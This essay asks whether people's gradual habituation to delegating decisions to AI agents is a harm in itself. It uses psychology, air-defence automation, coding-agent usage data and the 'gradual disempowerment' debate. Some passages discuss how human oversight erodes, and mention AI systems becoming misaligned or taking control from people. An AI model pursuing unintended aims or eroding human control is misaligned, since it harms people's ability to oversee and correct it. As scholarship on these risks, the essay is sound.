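# Habituation to Autonomous AI as a Harm in Its Own Right

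## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

Habituation to autonomous AI means that people gradually pay less attention to AI systems that make decisions for them, and object to them less. Psychologists can study whether this happens, and ethicists can ask whether it would matter. Both questions have become practical now that many people work every day with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software.

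A company might buy an AI system to help its recruiter with job applications. At first the system suggests a few applicants the recruiter may have overlooked. After an update it ranks all of them, and the recruiter reads from the top and rarely gets to the bottom. Some months later the system sends out interview invitations at five o'clock unless the recruiter stops it. In the end it sends the invitations, rejects everyone else and delivers a report on Friday. The recruiter agreed to each of these changes, or at least let it pass, and each was small compared with what was already in place. If the vendor had offered the final arrangement on the first day, the recruiter might well have refused.

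The claim is that when AI takes over decisions in small steps, repeated exposure leads people to accept a level of delegation that they never chose and would have refused if it had been introduced all at once. On this view, the change in what they accept is a harm regardless of its consequences.

The claim has an empirical part and a moral part, and a person can accept either without the other. The empirical part is that exposure raises acceptance without anyone deciding that it should. Surveys and experiments can support this or count against it. The moral part, which no experiment could settle, is that the change is a harm in its own right, meaning that it makes people worse off, or wrongs them, apart from any further bad effects. Someone who accepts the moral part thinks that something has gone wrong even if the recruiter's system picks better candidates than the recruiter ever did, treats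 applicants fairly and never breaks down.

The words "never chose" apply to the recruiter's change of attitude, since somebody did choose each step that led to it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The recruiter ended up as an observer, and at each stage a product team had decided to make that possible. But the recruiter did not set out to find the Friday report normal, and the vendor need not have intended that either.

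Formal approval also does not reliably show who made a decision. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer who studies a risk score and a procurement director who looks at a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the outcome, but the system has already filtered the options and put one first. Delegated decisions therefore have to include both those an AI system makes and those it settles in practice before a person formally approves them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a similar point well before AI agents existed, writing in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

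### Habituation in psychology

In psychology, habituation means that a person or animal responds less to something because they have encountered it repeatedly. For example, someone who moves next to a railway line might wake at the first few night trains but sleep through them a month later. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe it as an ability to learn to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up the vast majority of what reaches the senses at any moment. Habituation is usually useful, because an animal that startled at every rustle would have little time for anything else.

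The standard description of habituation dates to 1966, when Thompson and Spencer published a list of nine features. Florida State University's teaching page *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes the list. In 2007 a group of researchers, including Thompson, met to review it. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) made substantial changes to only a few of the features and added one on lasting habituation.

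The response shrinks with each repetition, usually fast at first and then more slowly, until it levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response comes back at least in part, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Dishabituation is the return of a faded response after a new or striking event. For example, a rat that has stopped startling at a tone may startle at it again after a sudden flash of light. But after several rounds of repetition and rest, the response fades faster than it did at first, and a dishabituating event that keeps happening also loses its effect.

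Other features on the list are relevant to gradual change. In the revised wording, quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019), weaker stimuli produce faster or more pronounced habituation, and very intense ones may produce no observable habituation. Habituation also carries over partly to similar stimuli. If delegation worked the same way, a small extension of an AI system's powers would draw a weak objection that soon faded, and the fading would carry over partly to the next, similar extension. People would still take notice of a large extension.

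The fact that responses fade is better established than the reason. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues test one explanation, a mathematical model by the psychologist Allan Wagner. It treats the memory of a stimulus as a large set of elements, each of which is inactive, active or refractory. The stimulus cannot activate an element again while it is refractory. In a typical simulation, the stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. At each later time step, 10% of the active elements become refractory, while only 2% of the refractory ones return to the inactive state. Because that return is so slow, many elements are still refractory when a second stimulus arrives 32 steps later, and the peak response is about half as large as the first.

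This effect wears off with rest. The model explains habituation that lasts from one session to the next by another mechanism, in which the animal learns to expect the stimulus in a particular setting and that expectation puts elements into the refractory state. A change of setting should therefore bring back part of the response. The model has rivals, but Dissegna and colleagues also point to evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it took place. By the same logic, a person who has stopped noticing an agent at the office might object to a very similar agent in a hospital.

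### Applying the idea to a society

Calling a whole society habituated extends the concept a long way. The classic list is based mostly on responses such as limb flexion in cats with severed spinal cords and startle in rats, and societies have no reflexes. Writers who apply the word to a society mean that exposure leads people to notice and object less, and that this happens across millions of people, some of whom arrive when the change is already under way.

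The extension holds only if people objected to begin with. People who never minded an AI system ranking job applicants have nothing to get used to. The objection must also fade because of the exposure, not because of something else that happened over the same years. Laboratory researchers deal with the same problem by ruling out changes in the senses and the muscles, because a rat that stops responding when it has gone deaf or its legs are tired has not habituated. Similarly, people may not object because they don't know that an AI system made a decision, like the deaf rat, or they may still object but have given up complaining, which is more like the tired one.

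A good way to test whether people have habituated to autonomous AI is to see whether their objections recover after a period without it. Objections that faded through mere exposure should return, at least for a time, but a break should make little difference if people changed their minds because the systems proved reliable. A scandal is a less reliable test, since bad news about AI gives people a new reason to object whether or not they had habituated.

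In many habituation experiments the stimulus stays the same from one trial to the next, but the recruiter's system does more each year. An animal that ignores a soft tone may still jump at a loud one, so for the claim to hold, people's weakened reaction to each increase in what the system does must carry over to larger increases. The weakening must also show in what managers, voters and regulators allow, because a society has not habituated in the relevant sense if individuals stop noticing but auditors and courts keep objecting.

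### Shifting baselines

A concept from fisheries science covers some of what the laboratory concept leaves out. A baseline is the state that people treat as normal and judge changes against. In a 1995 paper, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries", the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that experts compared badly depleted fish stocks with the stocks at the start of their own careers, rather than with those that existed before people exploited the fishery. Each new generation of experts started with smaller stocks and took them as normal. A shifting baseline moves along with the change people use it to judge, so they don't see the total change.

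Suppose a stock shrinks by 30% during each scientist's career. After three careers it has shrunk by about 66%, but each of the three scientists, measuring carefully and honestly, has recorded a loss of only 30%.

None of these scientists needs to have habituated for the larger loss to go unnoticed. Each may have been alarmed by the decline, but the people who remember the start retire. The same could happen with delegation. A recruiter who joins the company in the fourth year has no earlier objection that faded, because they have only known recruiting there with ranked lists and automatic invitations. Baselines may also shift within one person's memory, but experiments would have to test that. The popular image of a frog sitting still while its water slowly comes to the boil is a poor illustration of gradual change, since modern biologists report that frogs become restless as the water warms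 and jump out if they can.

### Related ideas that are easy to confuse with habituation

A recruiter who leaves the Friday report unread looks much the same from outside whatever the reason. Several concepts describe different reasons.

Normalisation is the process by which people come to see a practice as ordinary, and often therefore as acceptable. Habituation can cause it, but a practice can also become ordinary with very little prior exposure, because a law endorses it or every competitor adopts it in the same year.

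Resignation means going along with a practice one still objects to because resisting seems useless or too difficult or risky. The resigned recruiter dislikes the system as much as ever and would say so if asked in private. Resignation is therefore hard to distinguish from habituation in records of what people do, but somewhat easier to distinguish in surveys of what they think.

Trust calibration means adjusting how much one relies on a system to match the evidence of its reliability. A recruiter who checks less after reviewing two hundred of the system's choices and finding them sound has calibrated, while one who checks less because repetition has made them inattentive has habituated. If the system got worse, the first recruiter should rely on it less as the evidence changed, but the second might not notice.

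An adaptive preference is one formed by adjusting to the options available. It goes further than habituation, since the recruiter now likes leaving the invitations to the system, perhaps because the company no longer offers any other way of working. Philosophers disagree about whether a change can harm a person who has come to endorse it.

Aristotle used "habituation" in yet another sense. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he held that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Repetition in his sense builds a disposition to see what a situation calls for and to act on it, whereas in the psychologists' sense it weakens a response. Someone who hands over decisions might lose out in two separate ways, by noticing less and by getting less practice in judging.

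These distinctions affect what could help. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers or other responsible people deliberately renew it, might work on people whose objection has faded, because it makes them reconsider the power. Resigned people do not need that reminder, but they do need a way to refuse that would have an effect.

### How much people delegate at the end of 2026

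The most detailed figures are on software development and come from a company that sells the agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. In sessions where the agent also made most of the planning decisions, the average was about sixteen. Users now spend some 20 hours a week with the tool. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use,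 which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much people delegate.

The move from "asks first" to "acts unless stopped" has a real counterpart in the same product. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The agent used to ask the user to approve actions. Now an automated check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. This goes a little beyond the recruiter's third stage because a program now does much of the stopping, although users can switch back.

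Many users had already moved in that direction. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking through by reflex. That may be right, but the company also acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe, and an attentive user would have approved nearly all of those too.

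Most of what agents do still happens under some form of human supervision. Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy in February 2026, and the newsletter Latent Space reported its main figures. About 73% of tool calls (single actions in which an agent uses a piece of software) appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About half of the calls were for software engineering. It is uncertain how much supervision the 73% represents, since a person in the loop may only approve what the system has arranged.

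The figures for the rest of the economy are cruder because they count all firms that use AI, whether or not those firms let it make decisions. According to OECD figures that the World Economic Forum cites, 20.2% of firms in the countries with available data used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier.

People disagree about why acceptance of autonomous AI has grown along with its use, and about whether the reason matters. One view is that unchosen habituation is itself a harm. Another accepts that people habituate but holds that this matters only because of its effects, such as failing to notice when a system goes wrong. Two other views dispute that habituation explains the growing acceptance. One holds that acceptance has grown mostly because people have learned what the systems can do. The other holds that people are resigned rather than accustomed, and still object to what they go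 along with.

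## The view that unchosen habituation is itself a harm

On this view, something has gone wrong at the recruiter's company however well the system chooses, because people there stopped minding that software picks the staff without anyone ever deciding that it should.

A surgeon operating on your hernia might also remove your healthy appendix without asking. Even if you would have agreed beforehand and are glad of the result, you may still think the surgeon should have asked. People who regard unchosen habituation as a harm think a whole society can be in a similar position.

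### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the argument has four premises (1, 2, 3 and 5) and two conclusions (4 and 6):

1. A society has a claim to decide how much authority it hands over, and to whom or what.
2. A society decides such a matter only if its answer depends on reasons, so that different reasons could have led to a different answer.
3. Habituation changes the answer without passing through reasons.
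4. So when acceptance has grown through habituation, the society has not decided, even if most of its members now say they approve.
5. Defeating a claim to decide harms those who hold it, whether or not the outcome is good.
6. So unchosen habituation to autonomous AI is a harm in its own right.

The claim to decide how much to rely on AI does not require any particular decision. A society that debated the matter and then handed most of its hiring and lending to AI systems would have exercised the claim. Many people already value deciding for themselves in politics, and would want their country to govern itself even if a foreign administrator could run it more efficiently.

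The premise that habituation bypasses reasons can be tested with a counterfactual. A manager might object to automatic rejections in March but no longer object in November. If her objection would have faded just as much had the system been turning away good applicants all along, the quality of the system had nothing to do with her change of mind. If she would have kept objecting in that case, she was responding to evidence and had not merely got used to the rejections.

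The premise about harm is the most contentious. Suppose a flood destroys a town's ballot boxes, and officials install the candidate who would have won. Nobody has cheated and the town has the mayor it wanted, but the voters have lost their say, which is why most towns would hold the vote again. Habituation usually has no culprit either. Unlike the voters, though, people who have habituated don't feel that anything is missing. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter will deny that the voters lost anything of value, and no fact about habituation is likely to change their mind.

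None of the writers who come closest to this view sets out the whole argument, but several defend parts of it.

### Sleepwalking

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, describes unchosen technological change as "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He is puzzled that modern societies have rebuilt daily life around cars, telephones and computers with little discussion of what the changes would mean. People judged each device on narrow grounds, such as whether it met a need or made a profit, and discovered the larger effects later. Winner compares this to entering a series of social contracts and learning the terms "only after the signing".

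He blames two habits of thought. One is the faith that new machines are the reliable way to improve human life. The other is the idea that people who are not engineers just pick up tools for a purpose and put them down again, so the tools leave the rest of life unchanged.

One of Winner's examples is close to what psychologists call habituation. A student came to his office on the day an essay was due and said that it had crashed that morning. Winner took this as a comment on the essay's arguments, but the student meant that the shared computer it was written on had stopped working, and wanted him to accept this as an excuse. Winner realized that they were negotiating a new rule about excuses. He soon got used to crashing computers and the trouble they caused with hotel bookings and banking. He thinks people can see such a pattern forming when they first meet it, and that it later becomes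 as automatic as taking a shower. But Winner also had a reason to adjust, since computers did crash and students did lose their essays.

Winner rejects the idea that technology drives social change and leaves people no choice. The argument depends on this, because a society cannot lose its say over something it could never have decided. He also explains why people can have a real choice individually but change little collectively by using it. Anyone could turn off their own television, but by the 1980s television was so central to home life and conversation that doing so changed very little. None of the people who developed it had meant it to become a universal babysitter.

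Winner gives reason to think that a society can go through a great change that nobody decided on, even though people were making decisions the whole time. But he does not go as far as the numbered argument. He sets aside innovations that change little, and he wants people to ask in advance whether a technology would enlarge freedom, creativity and self-government, which is partly a question about results. His criticism would apply less strongly to a society that gained more of all three without deciding to.

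### Small decisions that add up to a large one

The economist Alfred Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, explains how this can happen even when everyone is paying attention. His example is the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959. The commuters who had been avoiding the train were dismayed.

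Invented figures show how the railway and its travellers could both act sensibly and get a result that neither wanted. Suppose the line costs $500,000 a year to run and sells $400,000 worth of tickets, and 20,000 people would each pay $10 a year just to know that the train will be there in a snowstorm. The line is then worth at least $600,000 a year to the people it serves, which is more than it costs. But no one sells that assurance, so the railway collects only $400,000 and closes the line. If each of those 20,000 people had paid $5 a year, the line would have survived and they would all have been better off. They were never offered that choice, and each traveller only decided how to get to Ithaca that day.

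The recruiter's company is in a similar position. At each update, a manager asks whether the new feature will save time this month and concludes that it will. Nobody asks whether software should choose the staff. Kahn's example therefore supports the claim that people can agree to every step without agreeing to the outcome.

The Ithaca case does not show that the change would be a harm if people ended up content. The problem in Ithaca was that people lost a train they wanted, as their dismay showed. If they had gradually stopped caring about the train during the 1950s, losing it would have disappointed no one, and an economist comparing the outcome with people's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Habituation changes the wishes as well as the outcome, so anyone who calls it a harm has to appeal either to the wishes people used to have or to how they lost them.

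### Coming to favour what one is used to

People's wishes can change without a reason in more than one way. In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Selinger and Rhee (2021) distinguish two ways people get used to surveillance. They may stop noticing it, and they may come to favour it. One commuter who passes the same station cameras every morning may have stopped thinking about them. Another may have come to feel that a station ought to have cameras, although she has learned nothing more about whether they prevent crime.

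Ceasing to notice something fits the laboratory concept of habituation fairly well, but coming to favour it is closer to an adaptive preference. Selinger and Rhee think research in moral psychology supports the claim that people typically come to favour surveillance when it is widespread. On their account, people who form beliefs this way lack good reasons for them. The second commuter's opinion is based on how common the cameras are, but a common practice can still be bad.

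This is the most direct support for the premise that habituation bypasses reasons, but the premise needs qualifying. A practice that has gone on for years without disaster has passed a kind of test, so its being common can be a reason to accept it, though a weak one. People can also find good reasons later for something they first accepted through exposure. If the recruiter grows comfortable with the system, then reviews two hundred of its choices and finds them sound, their comfort no longer rests on exposure alone. The harm must therefore lie in acceptance that still depends on exposure, since otherwise later thought could never put it right.

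In addition to citing the lack of reasons, Selinger and Rhee argue that the process can diminish people's autonomy, which fits the view that it is a harm in itself. But they also worry about its consequences, specifically that it contributes to a slippery slope towards less privacy and fewer civil liberties. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) extends this second worry to the law.

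### Automated air defence

Armed forces have been delegating decisions in small steps for much longer than companies have used AI agents. An air defence system uses radar to find incoming aircraft or missiles, identifies the threats and fires at them. Such systems generally have a manual mode, in which the operator authorizes each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own, within limits people have set, unless the operator stops it in time.

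*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. For many of the short-range systems, the time between detecting a target and engaging it is about six seconds, according to published sources. Engineers added automated functions bit by bit, often to cope with faster missiles or more targets at once, and the operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it without any single decision to take away their judgement.

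Bode and Watts argue that this has created a norm, by which they mean an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. In effect, someone with a few seconds to veto a machine's decision now counts as being in control. This norm grew out of how armed forces used the systems and spread as more states bought them, though policymakers never stated it. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, contrasts norms that arise this way with those people work out in public debate. The two can conflict. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, find that standards that emerge from developing and using such weapons often contradict more fundamental norms.

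Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody has defined what that involves. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the American Patriot missile system for the US Army, concluded that little more than "a warm body" at the control station would meet the requirement. Patriot ran in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. According to official statistics, it destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report found that it had brought down fewer than 9%.

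Over the next twelve years the Army became so confident in the automatic mode that it gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. In the Tornado case the system mistook the aircraft for a missile, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

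States now agree in general terms that people should keep control over the use of force, but they haven't settled how much control is enough. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that existing practice determines this instead, and that newer weapons continue the pattern. At least 15 militaries have loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then fly into it. Most manufacturers describe them as under human supervision. The company STM had advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone to attack without supervision, STM maintained that an operator fully performs its missions.

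People had debated some of this. Congress passed the 1987 law, and Human Rights Watch criticized automated air defences in a 2012 report. In 2014 a member of the House of Lords, speaking for the British Ministry of Defence, named the Phalanx naval gun as an exception to the rule that a person acquires every target. Bode and Watts argue that such scrutiny stayed marginal while international talks focused on future weapons.

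Some people who did examine the systems found them acceptable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, concluded in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they operate within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. Someone could have accepted those reasons when Phalanx entered service, so it is hard to attribute the campaign's conclusion to exposure to the systems.

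Wood (2026) makes a philosophical case for a similar conclusion in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that no one can stop after launch, because they can exercise control by setting limits beforehand on where it operates and what it may attack. He compares it to an office thermostat that he can change only early in the morning. It adjusts the temperature all day without him, but if the room gets too cold for a colleague with a medical condition, the room was still under his control and he failed to think ahead. If Wood is right, it is a mistake to look for human control in the operator's six seconds, since commanders may have exercised their judgement well before the attack. Bode and Watts had already argued that limits of this kind can fail, citing the accidents as evidence.

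The air defence case gives good evidence that armed forces can establish a standard for delegating lethal decisions with little public discussion. The evidence that habituation was the cause is much weaker. Bode and Watts examine equipment, procedures and five incidents in which systems brought down the wrong aircraft, but they do not measure anyone's attitudes. They rely on open sources and warn that crews' operating rules are often secret. Armed forces also had an obvious reason to automate, because people cannot react quickly enough to some missiles. The Army's confidence in Patriot seems to have rested partly on inflated success figures, and trusting bad figures is different from habituation. Most citizens have never encountered an air defence control station, so their lack of reaction probably reflects lack of exposure rather than habituation.

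The deaths also make it hard to isolate the harm that this view is about. Even if Patriot had never shot down a friendly aircraft, defenders of the view would argue that citizens had lost their say over when a machine may kill on their behalf. The accidents are not evidence for or against that claim.

### The objection that all culture drifts

It is hard to believe that every unchosen change in what people accept is a harm, because that would mean English speakers were harmed when they lost "thou". They used to say "thou" to their friends and "you" to their superiors, and over several generations most of them stopped without anyone deciding that they should. Manners change this way too. Many office workers would once have bristled if a junior colleague had used their first name, and their successors expect it. Exposure probably caused much of the change in both cases.

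A defender can answer that the argument covers only authority. Under the first premise, a society has a claim to decide who or what makes its decisions, and a change in pronouns doesn't affect who makes them. But this answer looks arbitrary unless there is some reason to treat authority as special.

One such reason is that handing over decisions weakens people's means of objecting later. English speakers who lost "thou" could still complain about it, and some who missed having a separate plural invented "y'all" and "youse". The recruiter, by contrast, may no longer be able to tell a good ranking from a bad one after four years of barely reading applications. The colleagues who used to screen applications by hand have moved to other jobs. Nobody follows up the rejected applicants, so evidence against the system doesn't reach anyone who might act on it. Similarly, Patriot crews with less training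 were less able to question the system's output. After the 2003 shootings, experts at the Army Research Laboratory ran tests meant to secure human control, but according to Bode and Watts these never led to significant changes in training.

This reply may seem to concede the objection, since losing the means of objecting sounds like one more bad consequence. A defender can say that being able to object is part of having a claim to decide, just as a right of appeal includes having a court to hear it. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Unchosen habituation lacks even the consent present in Mill's example.

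The reply narrows the view considerably. The narrower view excludes delegation that hardly affects people's ability to object, such as letting software correct their spelling, and it has less force where people can easily take the decision back, as users of Claude Code can by changing a setting. Some AI systems even make objecting easier. One that summarizes a council's planning documents, for example, could help residents find out what there is to object to. A defender of the view therefore has to show, for each system, that getting used to it reduces people's ability to refuse.

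A harder version of the objection is that habit also shaped the attitudes people started with. The recruiter was uneasy on the first day partly because they were used to people choosing staff, and nobody had ever decided that only people should do so. Passengers once felt uneasy in lifts without an attendant, and few would now call that unease a considered judgement that later generations lost. If exposure produced both the old objection and the new acceptance, it is unclear why the old objection should count as what the society really thinks.

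I think defenders should concede this point.

Their view doesn't require the first attitude to be right. While people still object, someone is likely to ask how much to delegate, but once the objection has faded, the question may never come up. On this version, habituation takes away the occasion for deciding, so a company can repair the harm by considering whether it wants the Friday report, even if it decides to keep it.

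### Who suffers the harm

In this argument, the claim belongs to a society, but a society is better or worse off only through the lives of its members. Defenders therefore need to show how individuals are harmed or explain how a group can have a claim of its own.

The recruiter may not be a victim, despite having habituated, because the recruiter never had the authority to decide how the company hires. Someone who joins in the fourth year has no earlier objection to lose. The applicants have the most at stake, but many of them deal with the system only once and so may not have habituated. If they have lost a say, it is because the managers got used to the system.

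Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how a change can hurt people who had little part in accepting it. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine in the late 1940s. It lowered the cost of harvesting but suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as output rose, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knew of no one who thought the developers had plotted this. Shoppers could get used to the tougher tomatoes without knowing that farm workers had lost their jobs.

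Another way to locate the harm in individuals is to give every citizen an equal share in the society's claim. Each share is tiny, since one vote in an electorate of 50 million almost never changes the result. An official who strikes a voter off the roll still does that person a serious wrong, because the voter loses their standing as one of the people who decide. Habituation might harm everyone in this way, including those who are content. The comparison is imperfect because the official singles out one voter, whereas habituation leaves everyone without a decision, as the flood did.

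Some groups have a way of making decisions, so they can hold a claim more straightforwardly. A parliament, for example, can set rules for when a weapon may fire without a person's approval. If officers and suppliers settle the matter through use instead, it is clear which body should have decided and who should have brought the question to it. The argument is much weaker for private life. When millions of people get used to letting an agent answer their messages and book their holidays, no public body has failed to make a decision it was responsible for, and each person arguably had the right to decide alone.

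## The view that habituation matters only for what it leads to

Most published warnings about gradual delegation concern its results. People who judge delegation only by its results would not mind that nobody at the recruiter's company ever decided to let software pick the staff. They would want to know whether the software picks well, and whether the company could take the job back if the software started picking badly.

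### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument of this kind, that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize it.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately shape them by voting and choosing what to buy. It is also because none of these systems can run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government, for example, needs workers who earn enough to pay tax and soldiers who will follow orders, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

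AI could remove a reason governments have to respond to their citizens. If AI systems did almost all work more cheaply than people, a government could live on taxes from AI companies' profits. Citizens could still vote, but a strike would achieve nothing, and a government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue often seem less responsive to citizens, and this may be a similar effect, although political scientists dispute how strong the pattern is. AI would also strengthen existing harmful incentives. For instance, a company that profits from compulsive phone use would get better at encouraging it.

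Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others, so governments might not protect people from an economy that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which leads to looser rules and so to more profit. At the end of this process people could no longer command resources or influence what happens, and in the worst case they could not get enough to live on.

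Before that, they might be doing very well. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while households' share of its income falls from 60% to 12%. Households then have twice as much to spend as before, so few would feel that anything had gone wrong, even though they have lost most of their economic influence.

### How much of this depends on habituation

Competition drives most of the process. A manager at the recruiter's company might dislike the Friday report as much in the fourth year as she did on the first day. But she will probably keep the system if a rival with a similar one fills jobs in three days and her own staff would need three weeks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the argument to armed forces, where failing to adopt a superior AI system may look irresponsible. A society could therefore become disempowered even if everyone in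 it stayed as alarmed as they were at the start.

Habituation plays a smaller role in the argument by weakening resistance. Laws and public disapproval can both limit delegation, but they depend on people noticing what is happening and caring about it. If each extension of an AI system's powers draws less protest than the last, companies that want to delegate more will face fewer obstacles. Rising incomes may also help the protest fade. But to prevent disempowerment, people would need more than renewed objections. They would also need a way to stop competitors from undercutting anyone who held back.

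### Whether everyone would lose power

The researcher Tom Davidson made the strongest published criticism in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that AI could end most people's wages and give governments less reason to look after them, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also have superintelligent advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson sees no good reason why they would fail to agree on a way to stop it.

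He therefore expects instead that either a small elite will end up with power or the AI systems will be misaligned, pursuing aims people did not intend. He guesses that each outcome is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering everyone.

Defenders of the original argument reply that formal ownership may give owners little control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. Similarly, an AI system that faithfully serves a ministry might leave the minister and the voters with nothing to do but formally approve its decisions. And a household that lives on its shares needs a government to enforce its property rights, even though that government no longer needs the household.

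The monarchy example also supports Davidson, since English kings did not just lose power gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Elites who are about to lose everything tend to notice and fight. But it makes little difference to ordinary citizens who is right. If Davidson is right, they lose their influence to a small group of people rather than to machines, and he agrees that this could happen gradually without anyone plotting it.

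Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if well-aligned AI systems would decide better, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Because gradual disempowerment happens slowly, he expects people to understand the problem better as it develops and to fix it then, with AI's help.

Habituation could do the most damage on this last point, because extra time only helps people who are still paying attention. When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines people coming to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own aims. They choose AI products that play down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. But the people he imagines change their minds largely because the new attitudes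 justify what they already do for profit or advantage, so mere exposure is at most part of the cause.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a related account in which things get visibly worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken a society's economy, politics and trust until an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

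She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, when fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into home networks through mirrors and refrigerators, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

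Kasirzadeh calls this a boiling frog scenario, but it may not need habituation. It is much easier to imagine people getting used to comfort than to identity theft and mass unemployment. They could object strongly to each of these harms and still miss the danger, because bank regulators deal with fraud, labour ministries deal with unemployment, and nobody is responsible for how the two interact.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts make people far too passive, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. He points out that English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and that the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on AI. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for people's drive to win back a freedom they feel is threatened. If AI systems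 provoke reactance, more exposure could lead people to object more. That would fit the laboratory finding that very intense stimuli may produce no habituation.

Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. This matters for shifting baselines because people who can't remember how hiring or lending used to work in their own country could still see how it works in a country that delegates less to AI.

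His criticism gives reason to think a smooth, unopposed slide is less likely, but not that a good outcome is much more likely, since protest can fail. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

### The normalization of deviance

Small steps can also end in a sudden accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and she called the process she found the "normalization of deviance". When an organization repeatedly departs from a safety standard and nothing terrible happens, its members come to regard the departure as normal.

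*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of the space shuttle Challenger. In the years before the disaster, engineers found erosion on the O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and they documented it openly. But every flight returned safely, and NASA took each return as confirmation that the shuttle could fly. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the O-rings might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. By then NASA, which had once expected people to show that a launch was safe, required anyone who wanted to stop one to show that it was unsafe. The launch went ahead, and Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

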